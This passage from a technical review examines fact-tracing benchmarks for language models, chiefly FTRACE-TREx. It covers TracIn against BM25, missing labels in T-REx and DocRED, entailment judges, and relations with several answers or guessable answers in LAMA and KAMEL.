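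An appendix breaks the MRR down by entity, which helps explain the gap. With the fine-tuned model, TracIn scored 99.5 for finding an example with the query's object and 88.7 for finding one with its subject, but only 48.6 for finding a sentence with the whole fact. BM25 scored 88.3, 85.7 and 77.6. (The appendix swaps the labels of the first two columns, which must be a mistake, since the baseline that matches answers scores 98 under "Subject".) So TracIn was better than BM25 at finding each name but much worse at finding the two together in the right relation. The two other Husains it retrieved for the BBC query fit this pattern.

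TracIn also did better with pretraining checkpoints than with fine-tuning checkpoints, which Akyürek and colleagues call surprising. The model supposedly learned the tested facts in fine-tuning, but the pretraining checkpoints come from the first fifth of an 80,000-step run, before it had trained on any of the masked examples.

Saturation offers a possible explanation, because early copies are less confident and have larger gradients. But the same appendix reports a second test, on facts that the model learned during pretraining, and there the order reverses: TracIn scored 64.2 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 54.5 with pretraining checkpoints. If saturation were the whole story, the fine-tuning copies should have done worse on facts that the model already knew. In both tests, TracIn worked better with copies from the phase in which the model did *not* learn the facts. This is hard to square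 with the idea that its score reflects when and where learning happened. (The scores of the two groups of facts aren't directly comparable, since facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many labelled proponents, but each comparison between checkpoints uses the same group of facts.)

### Layers and the end-of-sentence token

TracIn can compare gradients for all the model's weights or only for some layers. Akyürek and colleagues found that the embedding layer, the table of token vectors, worked best, as it had for hidden representations, whereas most earlier work had used the last layer. The structure of this table suggests why. In a model like mT5, which keeps its input table separate from its output layer, a text produces a gradient only for the tokens that it contains. Writing $E$ for the table and $g_t$ for the gradient of token $t$'s vector, the dot product reduces to

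$$\nabla_E L(z)\cdot\nabla_E L(q)=\sum_{t\in z\cap q} g_t(z)\cdot g_t(q)$$

As in BM25, only tokens that both texts share contribute, but BM25 computes their weights from word counts and TracIn computes them from the model. Akyürek and colleagues point out that the gradient reaches the table through every other layer, so each $g_t$ also contains information about context. Even so, the best gradient method in their study relies partly on word overlap.

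Every target ends with an end-of-sequence token, and whether the loss included this token affected the results more than the choice between methods did. Including it lowered TracIn's MRR by 24.8 points with the pretrained model, while 15 points separate the best TracIn from BM25. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the drop to mT5's pretraining, in which the model learned to fill several gaps per text. After one answer it predicts another, so it gets the end-of-sequence token wrong. This error is much the same in every example, so its gradient probably outweighs the part that differs between facts.

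Including the token raised MRR by 5.5 points (± 4.6) and recall@10 by 13 points for the fine-tuned model, which has learned to stop after one answer. Adding the recall gain to the figure in the table above would bring TracIn's recall@10 to about 69, well above BM25's 61. The main comparison apparently leaves this variant out, so the conclusion that BM25 wins is better supported for MRR than for recall.

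Yu and colleagues remove the end token and the gap marker from the loss and score only the answer. This matters with their log-odds loss because the model predicts these two tokens almost perfectly in every example, and the loss no longer suppresses such tokens.

Two other settings affected TracIn's MRR. Without normalisation, it fell by 32.9 points with the pretrained model but only 3.4 with the fine-tuned one. Adafactor, the optimiser that trained the model, rescales each weight's step according to the size of past gradients. Applying the same rescaling to the gradients in TracIn raised MRR by 7.2 points with the pretrained model and 3.8 with the fine-tuned one.

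### Reconciling the counts

Akyürek and colleagues give different sizes for the benchmark in the text, in a table and in the table's caption. The released data settles most of the conflicts:

| Quantity | Text | Caption | Table | Released data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked examples | | 1M | 1,560,453 | 1,560,453 |
| Queries | 31k | 27k | 31,479 | 31,479 |
| Sentences | 448k | | | 484,408 |
| Facts per example | 3 | | 8.28 | |

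The dataset card confirms the table's figures for examples and queries. The caption probably describes an earlier version of the data, but *FASTTRACK* (2024), which introduces a later tracing method, repeats both of its numbers. The sentence count of 484,408 comes from Yu and colleagues. The "448k" in the original text may be 484k with two digits swapped.

The two figures for facts per example, three and 8.28, are harder to reconcile. They may be averages over different units. Suppose one sentence has one fact and two masked versions, and another has nine facts and 18 masked versions. The average is five facts per sentence but $(2\times1+18\times9)/20=8.2$ per masked version, because the sentence with nine facts counts 18 times. In the same way, an average of three facts per sentence could become 8.28 per masked example. The text's "three" could also be the number of masked versions per sentence,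 which is 3.2 in the released data.

The average of 83 labelled proponents per query counts masked versions, and at 3.2 versions per sentence it corresponds to about 26 sentences. If every query had 26, even a perfect ranking could reach a recall@10 of only 38%, yet BM25 reached 61%. Most of the tested facts must therefore have far fewer sentences, while a few very common facts raise the average.

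The training set also covers far more than the queries do, with 552,381 facts in 488 relations compared with 31,479 facts in LAMA's 41 relations. Over 94% of the training facts are never queried, but they still influence the model, and a tracing method can retrieve their sentences by mistake.

### How researchers use it now

FTRACE-TREx is still in use four years after its release, though recent studies rely less on its labels. Yu and colleagues (October 2026) keep its corpus and queries but judge a method by removing its highest-ranked examples, retraining the model and measuring how many facts the model loses. They took this test from *TRAK* (2023), which used it to argue that its own gradient method scored below BM25 because of the benchmark's labels.

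Jiao and colleagues consider earlier factual tests, including FTRACE, biased towards methods that detect shared words, because queries and training examples overlap in wording. They evaluated methods on the older settings and also built a new test with paraphrased text. Akyürek and colleagues had already acknowledged that LAMA and T-REx share surface forms, which can favour BM25, and they added a synthetic half to the benchmark partly for this reason.

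Surveys have been less critical. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to trace model outputs to their origins, lists FTRACE among the standard datasets for tracing training data and names precision@k and MRR as the usual metrics. Its table gives FTRACE's domain as news and its year as 2023, although the sentences come from Wikipedia and the FTRACE paper appeared in 2022. More importantly, the survey introduces FTRACE as one of the datasets that typically support evaluation by approximate counterfactual influence, the effect of removing an example from training. FTRACE's labels don't measure that effect, because they come from matching identifiers.

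Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), who cite FTRACE as related work, argue in *DataDignity* that many provenance tests are too easy because the source, question and answer share rare names or distinctive phrases, so a method that only compares words can succeed without identifying the source. Their own benchmark uses fabricated articles and adds decoys that keep a document's topic and entity name but lack the facts needed for the answer. FTRACE-TREx has no deliberately added decoys of this kind, though other sentences about the same person can have a similar effect.

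## Finding the sentences that the alignment missed

A sentence that states a fact but isn't labeled with it is a false negative, and a tracing method loses points for retrieving it. The crowdsourced evaluation of T-REx measured only precision, so the dataset's label recall and number of false negatives are unknown.

### Why a sentence goes unlabelled

Some sentences lack a label because the knowledge base lacks the triple. Distant supervision often assumes that two entities are unrelated if the knowledge base doesn't list a relation between them, so a sentence that mentions both serves as an example of no relation. Roller, Agirre and colleagues (2015) call this a closed-world assumption in *Improving distant supervision using inference learning*. But knowledge bases have large gaps. Hao, Yu and Hu (2021), in *Knowing False Negatives*, cite an estimate that over 70% of the people in Freebase,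 an older knowledge base, had no recorded birthplace. In a dataset that aligns Freebase with *New York Times* articles, they found a sentence that was labeled as stating no relation even though it reported that the jazz pianist Romano Mussolini had died in Rome.

These gaps matter less in fact tracing than in relation extraction (finding relations in text), the task for which researchers build most aligned datasets. Tracing queries also come from the knowledge base, so if it has no triple for Mussolini's place of death, no query covers it. A gap matters mainly when the knowledge base has a slightly different version of the fact. The sentence that gives Max Riemelt's birthplace as East Berlin may be an example, if Wikidata listed Berlin.

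The other causes affect tracing directly. The linker may not recognise a name, as probably happened with the vice admiral Scott Allen Fry. The sentence may use a pronoun, or it may word the fact in a way that the software doesn't match. Such paraphrases were the most common cause of misses in FactNet. The sentence may also imply the fact without stating it, as "born in Honolulu" implies "born in Hawaii".

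The right label for a sentence that uses a pronoun depends on the unit of text. Chang and colleagues don't count a pronoun as a mention of an entity, since the sentence on its own doesn't state the fact. The sentence about Riemelt's role in *Sense8*, which calls him "He", would therefore get no label. This rule is reasonable for a pool of isolated sentences, but in the whole document his name appears one sentence earlier, so a model trained on the document can learn the fact from it.

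### Relabelling DocRED

DocRED, a dataset of relations between entities anywhere in a document, provides the best measurement of missing labels. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Revisiting DocRED* that many of the triples the best models were penalized for predicting were correct.

DocRED missed true triples because its annotators reviewed only a short list of candidates for each document. An average document has 19.5 entities, which make about 390 ordered pairs, and with 96 relations this gives some 38,000 possible triples, too many to check by hand. The list contained on average 19.9 triples from Wikidata and 7.8 from a relation-extraction model. Annotators kept about 12.5 of these, and every triple that wasn't on the list counted as false.

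Tan and colleagues made a longer list with better models, in three steps:

1. They divided 4,053 documents into four parts, trained three models on three of the parts, and used the models to score the possible triples in the fourth. They rotated the parts until every document had scores from models that hadn't trained on it.
2. They kept the triples that scored above a high threshold and merged the lists from the three models.
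3. Two annotators read each document and decided whether each suggested triple followed from it. A third settled disagreements.

They also added triples by logical rules, mostly for relations that come in pairs. If A is a sibling of B, for example, then B is a sibling of A, but DocRED sometimes had only one of the two. The result is Re-DocRED. The 1,000 evaluation documents went through the whole procedure twice:

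| Triples per document | Training documents | Evaluation documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original DocRED | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| Added by annotators | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| Added by logical rules | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Re-DocRED | 28.1 | 34.7 |

The original labels therefore covered about 35% of the triples now known in the evaluation documents. The real share is probably lower, because a third round would probably have found more triples. Annotators accepted only 43% of the suggestions in the second round, down from 79% in the first, but the second round still added six triples per document.

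This 35% can't serve as an estimate for T-REx. Many of the missing triples were absent from Wikidata and would never have become tracing queries, and many DocRED triples depend on more than one sentence, which makes them easier to miss. The figure still shows that precision alone can be misleading, since DocRED's labels had all passed human review.

The new labels raised the scores of four models by 12.6 to 14.4 points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. KD-DocRE, the strongest of them, rose from 64.1 to 78.3. These gains reflect two changes, because Tan and colleagues replaced both the training labels and the test labels. They also trained KD-DocRE on the old labels and tested it on the new ones. Its precision was 92.1%, but it found only 32.1% of the triples, for an F1 of 47.6. It had scored 16.5 points higher on the old test because the training and test labels had the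 same kinds of gaps, and the model had learned to leave out what the labels left out. Tracing methods don't train on a benchmark's labels, but a method can benefit in a similar way if it tends to find the same kind of sentence as the alignment.

A controlled test on Re-TACRED, a dataset of sentences with one pair of entities each, gives cleaner evidence. When 30% of the relation labels in the training, development and test sets were deliberately replaced with "no relation", F1 fell from 90.9 to 68.5. But when the model only had to choose the relation for pairs already known to be related, F1 fell only from 96.8 to 96.5. The missing labels lowered F1 by causing correct answers to be counted as wrong, and a tracing benchmark does the same with sentences that state a fact but aren't labelled with it.

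### What missing labels do to tracing scores

Consider a perfect tracing method that ranks every sentence stating the fact above every sentence that doesn't. Suppose there are many true sentences and each has a label with probability $r$, independently of the others. The first label then falls at rank $k$ if the first $k-1$ sentences lack one and the next has one, which happens with probability $r(1-r)^{k-1}$. The expected reciprocal rank is

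$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{r(1-r)^{k-1}}{k}=\frac{r}{1-r}\,\ln\frac{1}{r}$$

The chance that at least one of the top ten sentences has a label, which is the method's expected hit rate@10, is $1-(1-r)^{10}$. Some values:

| Label recall $r$ | Expected reciprocal rank | Expected hit rate@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

So when half the labels are missing, a perfect method loses almost a third of its MRR but almost none of its hit rate. An MRR of 0.6 on such a benchmark could be close to the best possible score.

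The loss is smaller for facts that few sentences state. If a fact has only two true sentences and $r$ is 0.5, the perfect method's expected reciprocal rank is 0.83. This counts only facts with at least one label, because a fact with no labels never becomes a query. Missing labels can therefore make tracing look easier for rare facts than for common ones, even if the method is equally good at both.

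Labels missing at random in this way don't change which method scores higher on average. Suppose a worse method puts an irrelevant sentence before each true one, so the true sentences are at ranks 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its reciprocal rank is always half that of the perfect method, whatever the value of $r$. With complete labels the two methods score 1.0 and 0.5. With half the labels missing they score 0.69 and 0.35, so the difference between them is smaller.

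Biased gaps can change the order. Take three made-up sentences that all tell a reader which country Carleton College is in:

- A: "Carleton College is a small college in the USA."
- B: "The college in Northfield is one of the best known in the United States."
- C: "Carleton has taught students in Minnesota for over a century."

Only A repeats both names from the query, so only A gets a label. A method based on word overlap ranks the sentences A, C, B and scores 1.0 on the benchmark. A method that matches meaning or estimates influence ranks them B, C, A and scores 0.33. All three sentences support the answer, so both rankings should score 1.0.

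The four models in Re-DocRED ranked the same before and after relabelling, so the missing labels in DocRED didn't favour any of them much. But all four are neural networks trained on the same labels. Tracing studies compare methods that work in very different ways, and BM25 depends on repeated names much as the alignment does, so there is more reason to expect missed sentences to bias the comparison.

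### Adding labels by string matching

After merging KILT with T-REx, Chang and colleagues knew which abstracts stated a fact but not which sentences did. They first labeled a sentence only if it contained the annotated positions of the subject, the object and the relation. This produced many false negatives, because T-REx often fails to annotate an entity. Requiring an annotated relation may have added to the problem, since SPO, the T-REx rule with the same requirement, aligned far fewer triples with text than AllEnt did.

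They therefore added a looser rule. If T-REx had aligned the fact with an abstract, they also labelled every sentence in that abstract that contained a known name of each entity, ignoring case. The average of 2.5 labelled sentences per fact includes these additions.

The rule can still pick the wrong sentence. In the Andorra record, it would label the opening sentence for the official language, as NoSub does, and miss the sentence that states the language. The rule also misses sentences in abstracts that T-REx never aligned with the fact. If the article on East Berlin mentioned Riemelt's birth there, for example, the sentence would stay unlabelled unless T-REx had already attached the triple to that article. But without this restriction, the rule would be plain distant supervision, with its errors about capitals and borders.

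Short names cause further misses. Chang and colleagues dropped all alternative names of fewer than three characters, so a sentence that places a college in "the US" or "the UK" doesn't match on those words. Keeping these names would have caused false matches, because "US" in lower case is the same as the pronoun "us".

They acknowledge that string matching slightly biases the labels towards lexical matching. If the bias were strong, BM25 should beat methods that can match different wordings. But Gecko, a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, did about as well as BM25. With the original prompts, Gecko had an MRR of 0.620 and BM25 had 0.592. With two other sets of prompt templates, BM25 led by 0.617 to 0.593 and by 0.603 to 0.579. Which one scored higher depended on the wording of the queries, so neither had a clear advantage.

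Both methods lead TrackStar, the gradient method, by much more, probably for other reasons. BM25's MRR was 0.23 higher than TrackStar's with the string-matched labels and 0.30 higher on web text, where an entailment model supplied the labels. The two tests also used different pools, so this is not a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that less lexical labelling would close the gap.

*FASTTRACK* avoids alignment in one of its two tests by using VitaminC, a dataset built from factual revisions to Wikipedia. Each revision yields one passage that supports a claim and one that refutes it. The candidate pool has 10,000 pieces of evidence, and the queries are claims that this evidence supports. Word overlap should help less here, because a passage and its revised version can share most of their words but disagree on the fact. Labels may still be missing, so a method may get no credit for finding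 evidence from a different revision that also supports the claim.

### Entailment models as judges

In unaligned text, such as ordinary web pages, names alone are too weak a signal that a passage supports a fact. Chang and colleagues trained their models on C4, a web corpus, and used an entailment model to decide whether a passage retrieved from it supports the fact. The entailment model is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, fine-tuned on synthetic data and on hard examples of one text supporting or contradicting another.

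The judge works on short stretches of text, but a C4 passage can be up to 2,048 tokens long. A program therefore splits each passage into sentences and slides a three-sentence window along it. The judge scores each window for whether it supports the query, and the passage gets its highest window score. A score of at least 0.5 counts as support. The window also helps with pronouns, because the name a pronoun refers to is often in the previous sentence.

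Taking the highest score makes the judge more likely to wrongly accept long passages, since every window is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant windows, and that its mistakes are independent. An irrelevant passage of five sentences has three windows and a 3% chance of being accepted, while one of 50 sentences has 48 windows and a 38% chance. The real difference would be smaller, because the judge makes similar mistakes on overlapping windows. In practice, the gradient method without normalisation almost always retrieved long passages that the judge wrongly accepted, so Chang and colleagues left its MRR and recall out of their results. They say both figures should be very close to zero.

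The judge's errors also add up over a list of results. If it accepts 5% of irrelevant passages, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. A method that retrieved nothing relevant would then have a hit rate@10 of 0.40 and an MRR of about 0.13. If one method truly finds a supporting passage for 60% of the queries and another for 20%, their measured rates would be about 76% and 52%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

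So the hit rate, which missing labels hardly affect, is the most affected by a lenient judge. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge errs on a whole query at once, for example because it misreads the name, the false hits fall on fewer queries and inflate the hit rate less. If the mistakes were completely dependent, the inflation would be only 5%.

### How good the judge was

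To measure the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues annotated 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They report a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of 11%. These seem to be shares of each hundred, which would mean that 13 accepted passages didn't support the fact and 11 rejected ones did. They describe 54% of the errors as "fuzzy" cases, in which the passage implies the fact but may not strictly entail it. That percentage is consistent with a total of 24 errors, 13 of them fuzzy.

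Read this way, the 13% is not the rate in the calculation above, which concerns the share of *irrelevant* passages that the judge accepts. To get from one to the other, one needs the share $m$ of all retrieved passages that the judge accepts:

$$\text{irrelevant passages accepted}=\frac{0.13m}{0.13m+0.89(1-m)},\qquad \text{label recall}=\frac{0.87m}{0.87m+0.11(1-m)}$$

The same hand check is compatible with very different judges:

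| Share of passages accepted ($m$) | Irrelevant passages accepted | Chance of a spurious hit in ten irrelevant passages | Supporting passages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 15% | 47% |
| 30% | 5.9% | 46% | 77% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 74% | 89% |

For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, the judge accepted close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten results, so the lower rows are more realistic for that method. A method that retrieves fewer supporting passages would have a lower $m$, but applying the first row to it would be a mistake, because the judge is more likely to accept some irrelevant passages than others. The 200 annotated passages don't show whether its rate of accepting irrelevant passages differs between methods. A better check would annotate a separate sample of passages for each method. The same applies to any automatic judge, including a large language model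 asked whether a passage supports a claim.

Human annotators make mistakes too. Another team had two experts annotate 96 DocRED documents from scratch. Tan and colleagues checked the triples this added and judged 293 of 2,057 to be wrong, compared with 76 of 2,067 in their own relabelling of the same documents. Because they were comparing a rival dataset with their own, the exact difference may not be reliable. A quarter of the errors came from misreading the definition of a relation, such as using "creator" for the architect of a museum. In 22%, the annotators drew a conclusion that the text didn't support. For example, a school's list of former pupils gives the years that the rugby player Louis Deacon spent there, 1991 to 1995, and the annotators took them for the years of his birth and death.

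Another 19% came from the annotators' common knowledge. For example, they marked Iași as being in Moldavia, although the text doesn't say so. Some T-REx crowd workers made the same kind of mistake when they accepted that East Berlin was the capital of East Germany. Such errors are a particular problem for fact tracing, where labels are meant to separate text that states a fact from text that only mentions things a reader already associates with it.

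Annotating a document from scratch took 40 minutes and cost 48 yuan, while two rounds of checking machine suggestions took 15 minutes and cost 15.8 yuan. But annotators see only the models' suggestions, so a triple that all the models miss is still left out of the annotations.

### Judging only what the methods retrieve

Information retrieval has long had the same problem, because nobody can read millions of documents for every test question. In evaluations such as NIST's TREC, the organisers pool the highest-ranked documents from all participating systems, and people judge only those. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant, which is fair to the participants but can penalise a system developed later. If eight of the later system's top ten documents are relevant but three of those eight were never in the pool, its precision@10 is measured as 0.5 instead of 0.8.

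T-REx labels resemble relevance judgments pooled from a single system, the alignment software. No tracing method contributed to that pool, so a method gets no credit for finding a correct sentence that the software missed. This lowers scores most for the methods least like the software.

Re-DocRED provides a small test of how large this penalty can be. Three models supplied the suggestions that annotators reviewed, and a fourth, JEREX, did not. JEREX gained 13.6 points of F1 from the new labels, compared with 14.2 to 14.4 for the others, as expected if the labels favoured the models that contributed suggestions. When all four had extra training on distantly supervised data, JEREX gained 12.6 points and the others 13.7 to 14.0. The contributors' advantage of about one point is small next to the total gain, and part of it may reflect JEREX being the weakest model.

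On C4, Chang and colleagues run the judge on whatever each method retrieves. This avoids penalizing newer methods, since their top ten passages can be judged in the same way as those of older methods if the same judge is available. But nobody knows how many supporting passages the corpus contains, so recall in the usual sense, the share of all supporting passages that a method finds, can't be computed. The remaining metrics are MRR and the hit rate, and the judge's false positives affect the hit rate more.

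### Sentences that only imply the fact

Better software can fix unlinked names and missed paraphrases. Handling indirect statements, which Akyürek and colleagues name as a weakness of their real-world test, also requires deciding whether such statements count as expressing the fact.

An entailment model decides case by case whether a passage supports a fact, and its decisions can be hard to predict. Chang and colleagues' judge accepted a passage placing Victoria Park in the northern part of London's East End as support for the answer "United Kingdom". String matching could not have found this passage, because it never mentions the United Kingdom. The judge rejected the passage about van Scheltema's birth in Amsterdam as support for his native language. Both decisions are defensible, since London is in the United Kingdom but a birthplace only suggests a language. In the 54% of errors that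 were "fuzzy", the judge and the annotators disagreed about whether such an inference was strong enough to count as support.

Roller and colleagues used the knowledge base itself to look more systematically for false negatives in medical abstracts. Their algorithm takes random walks through the knowledge base to learn which chains of relations tend to connect the same pairs of entities as a target relation. For example, two people who share a parent are usually siblings, so the chain "has parent, is parent of" predicts "sibling". If such a chain linked two entities in a sentence marked as negative, Roller and colleagues removed the sentence from the training data.

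The filter removed over half of the negative sentences, reducing them from 5.1 to 2.3 for every positive one. Some of those removed were probably genuine negatives about closely related entities. Filtering still raised F1 on held-out data from 56.6 to 65.4, with recall rising from 51.8% to 77.1% and precision falling from 62.3% to 56.9%. Removing the same number of negatives at random gave an F1 of 55.6, so the choice of sentences mattered. The held-out labels come from the same incomplete knowledge base, but the filter also helped on 800 sentences that medical experts had labelled by hand, where F1 rose from 43.4 to 51.1 for the relation "may treat" and from 31.0 to 39.0 for "may prevent".

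A tracing benchmark could use the same idea to exclude flagged sentences from the candidate pool, so that they don't affect a method's score, or to label them as indirect proponents. For example, a sentence giving Honolulu as Obama's birthplace would count as an indirect proponent for the query about Hawaii, because the chain "born in, located in" leads from Obama through Honolulu to Hawaii.

The second option raises the question of where to stop labeling. A model can use the sentence about Honolulu only if it has also learned that Honolulu is in Hawaii, so there is as much reason to label the sentences that taught it this. They would then become proponents for everyone born in Honolulu. Longer chains of inference make the set grow quickly, and some inferences, such as from birthplace to native language, are only usually correct. Akyürek and colleagues avoided the issue in the synthetic half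 of FTRACE by relating invented entities at random, so that no fact follows from another.

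## Relations with several right answers, ambiguous names and guessable answers

Even with accurate labels, a fact makes a poor test if its query has several right answers, its subject shares a name with something else, or a model can guess the answer without having learned the fact. How often these problems occur depends largely on the relation.

### How many objects a subject can have

In a one-to-one relation, each subject has one object and each object belongs to one subject, as with countries and their capitals. In a many-to-one relation, each subject has one object but many subjects share it, as with people and their native languages. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can have several objects and an object can have several subjects. For example, Germany borders Poland and Denmark, and Poland also borders other countries.

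Adolphs and colleagues give the counts for the T-REx part of LAMA:

| Relation type | Example | Relations | Facts | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | has capital | 2 | 937 | 3% |
| Many-to-one | native language | 23 | 20,006 | 59% |
| Many-to-many | shares border with | 16 | 13,096 | 38% |

A many-to-many relation allows several objects, but LAMA usually lists only one. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) count only 1,035 queries with more than one listed answer among the 31,479 in their version of LAMA. Some subjects with one listed answer have only one object, but for the others LAMA accepts just one of the right answers.

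### When several objects are right

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example "Germany shares a border with ___". LAMA lists "Poland" as the answer and counts "Denmark" as an error. Germany has nine neighbours, so a model that knew all of them and gave each the same probability would have only a one-in-nine chance of putting Poland first. Its loss on "Poland" would be $\ln 9$, about 2.2, even though it had nothing left to learn about the borders.

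When a relation has several right answers, whether a fact reaches the tracing test can depend on which answer the model ranks first. FTRACE keeps a query only if the model's first prediction after fine-tuning is the object that LAMA lists. A model could learn all nine of Germany's neighbours from the fine-tuning sentences and still fail this test because it ranked Denmark first when LAMA lists another country.

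The labels have a similar problem because T-REx stores each border as a separate triple. A sentence stating that Germany borders Denmark is therefore not a labelled proponent for the query whose expected answer is Poland. This is reasonable when the researcher is tracing the answer "Poland". But if the model said "Denmark" and the researcher wants to know why, retrieving any sentence that supports the model's answer counts as a mistake.

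A query can also be ambiguous because its template doesn't specify what kind of object is expected. Adolphs and colleagues give the example of asking whom the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer plays for, when both Bayern Munich and Germany were right answers. Adding "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" to the prompt shows that the question is about national teams. In their experiments, examples helped most with ambiguous relations such as "located in" and "is a", and least with clear ones such as "capital of". With ten examples about similar subjects, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 41.7% on many-to-one relations but fell from 68.0% to 62.6% on one-to-one relations. Some LAMA errors therefore come from unclear questions rather than missing knowledge.

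### Examples that share only the answer

In many-to-one relations, thousands of training examples can have the same answer, so a method can raise its score by retrieving examples with the right answer while ignoring the subject. The 31,479 queries in FTRACE have only 2,266 different objects, or about 14 queries per object.

Gradient methods tend to do this, and the last layer of the model shows why. This layer multiplies a hidden representation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities $p$. Let $e$ be a vector with a 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. If a training example $z$ and a query $q$ both have answers of one token, the dot product of their gradients in this layer is

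$$\nabla_W L(z)\cdot\nabla_W L(q)=\big[(p_z-e_z)\cdot(p_q-e_q)\big]\,(h_z\cdot h_q)$$

The bracket compares the answers, and the factor after it compares the contexts. When the model gives every token a low probability in both texts, the bracket is close to 1 if the answers match and close to 0 if they don't. An example about one French speaker can therefore score well on a query about another.

The same formula shows what happens when several answers are right. Suppose the model gives each of Germany's neighbours a probability of 1/9, both for the query and for two training examples. For the example with the answer "Poland", the bracket is $1/9-2/9+1=8/9$. For the example with the answer "Denmark", it is $1/9-2/9=-1/9$, so a true statement about Germany's borders gets a negative score. Training on it would raise the probability of "Denmark" and take some of that probability from "Poland".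 (This is exact only for the last layer, but the gradients of all earlier layers pass through it.)

Akyürek and colleagues noticed that the methods often retrieved examples with the same answer as the query. They therefore added 100 random examples with that answer to each query's candidate pool, so that matching the answer wouldn't be enough. Their baseline, which only matches the answer, has an MRR of 14.5 on the real facts and 36.5 on the invented ones.

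The baseline probably does better on invented facts because each has 62 labelled proponents, while most of the tested real facts have few. Suppose a pool contains 100 unrelated examples with the right answer, and the baseline ranks everything with that answer in random order. If two labelled proponents also have that answer, the expected reciprocal rank is 0.08. If 30 do, it is 0.44.

TracIn scores well above the baseline on both kinds of facts, so it uses more than the answer. But given the baseline, an MRR of 36 on the invented facts would not be evidence of tracing.

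The preference for matching answers also appears in a much larger search. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to rank 365 million web passages, and 62% of the passages in its top ten matched at least one word of the answer. The researchers suggest that such passages make the model more likely to produce that answer in general. If so, the passages do influence the prediction, but a benchmark that labels only statements of the fact does not count them as correct.

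### Guessing from a name or from the commonest answer

In a many-to-one relation, a model can often guess the object from the subject's name. Petroni and colleagues tested BERT-large on where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born. Its top five predictions were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, which together had about 65% of the probability. The right answer, Florence, had roughly the same probability as Rome, so the model may have predicted Italian cities only because the name is Italian.

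Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, tested how much of BERT's score on LAMA comes from such guesses. BERT-base gave French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, which is correct. But it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They removed guessable facts from LAMA with two filters:

1. **String match.** They deleted a fact if its answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of the facts overall and 81% of those about manufacturers.
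2. **Person names.** For relations such as nationality, native language and birthplace, they asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of the person's name is common. If the right answer was among BERT's top three for either part, they deleted the fact. This removed 56% of the facts about nationality and 58% of those about native language.

They then compared BERT with a variant that replaces the subject's name with a vector for that entity, learned from Wikipedia. The variant doesn't see the spelling of the name, so it can't guess from it. The figures show how often the first prediction was right, averaged over relations:

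| Facts tested | BERT-base | Variant with entity vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the string filter | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| After both filters | 20.2% | 28.2% |

The two models tie on the full set, but the variant leads by eight points on the filtered set. The person-name filter is somewhat biased against BERT, because it removes the facts that BERT associates with names. But the string filter doesn't depend on BERT, and it accounts for 6.9 of the 9 points that BERT lost. *BERT-kNN* (2020), which adds a Wikipedia search to BERT, led plain BERT by about ten points on LAMA and by more on the filtered set.

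Newer models can guess from names too. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), methods based on large language models predicted people's nationalities from their names, choosing among 99 countries, and did notably better than classifiers trained for the task. The best method prompted the model to recall famous people with similar names.

A model can also score well by giving the most common answer. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the right answer for 72% of LAMA's facts about continents, because the random sample from Wikidata includes many small Antarctic islands such as Brooklyn Island. Kalo and Fichtel cite an earlier result that always giving each relation's most common answer in a training set gets 17.3% of LAMA right. A model that starts with random weights reaches 21% after fine-tuning on that training set.

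Guessable answers are a problem for FTRACE, which treats answers that become correct during fine-tuning as newly learned facts. Some of those answers may be right because fine-tuning taught the model which objects are common. In that case, the prediction comes from the many examples with that object, and the few sentences about the subject may have had little effect. FTRACE uses mT5's predictions before fine-tuning to filter out facts the model could already guess, but this doesn't remove facts it learned to guess during fine-tuning.

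### Scoring a set of answers

In Kalo and Fichtel's KAMEL, a dataset for measuring factual knowledge, a query can have up to ten right answers, each listed with its alternative names. They took 200 test queries for each of 234 Wikidata relations, 46,800 in all, from facts they had matched to the full text of English Wikipedia. About 9% of the queries have more than one answer, compared with 3% in LAMA.

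The prompt includes worked examples with answers separated by semicolons, so that the model can list several. For the languages that Natalie Portman speaks, the listed answers are English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that answers English, Spanish, French and Italian gets three of its four answers right (75% precision) and finds three of the five listed languages (60% recall), for an F1 of 67%. LAMA would have listed only one language and marked the model right or wrong.

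OPT-13b, the best model that Kalo and Fichtel tested, had an F1 of 17.6% on KAMEL. The models scored only a little above 5% on queries with two answers and between 1% and 5% on queries with more. The prompts may partly explain this, because their worked examples often had a single answer and so didn't show the model that it should continue after the first. On 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA, OPT-13b scored 24.0% on KAMEL and 52.9% on LAMA. KAMEL has too few queries with several answers for them to explain most of that gap, but it also has longer answers and more obscure entities.

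KAMEL reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate it. Kalo and Fichtel removed most facts in which the subject's name contains the answer, but always giving the most common answer for each relation still gets an F1 of 9.7%, more than half of OPT-13b's score. OPT-13b scored highest on animal breed, at 93%, because most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds.

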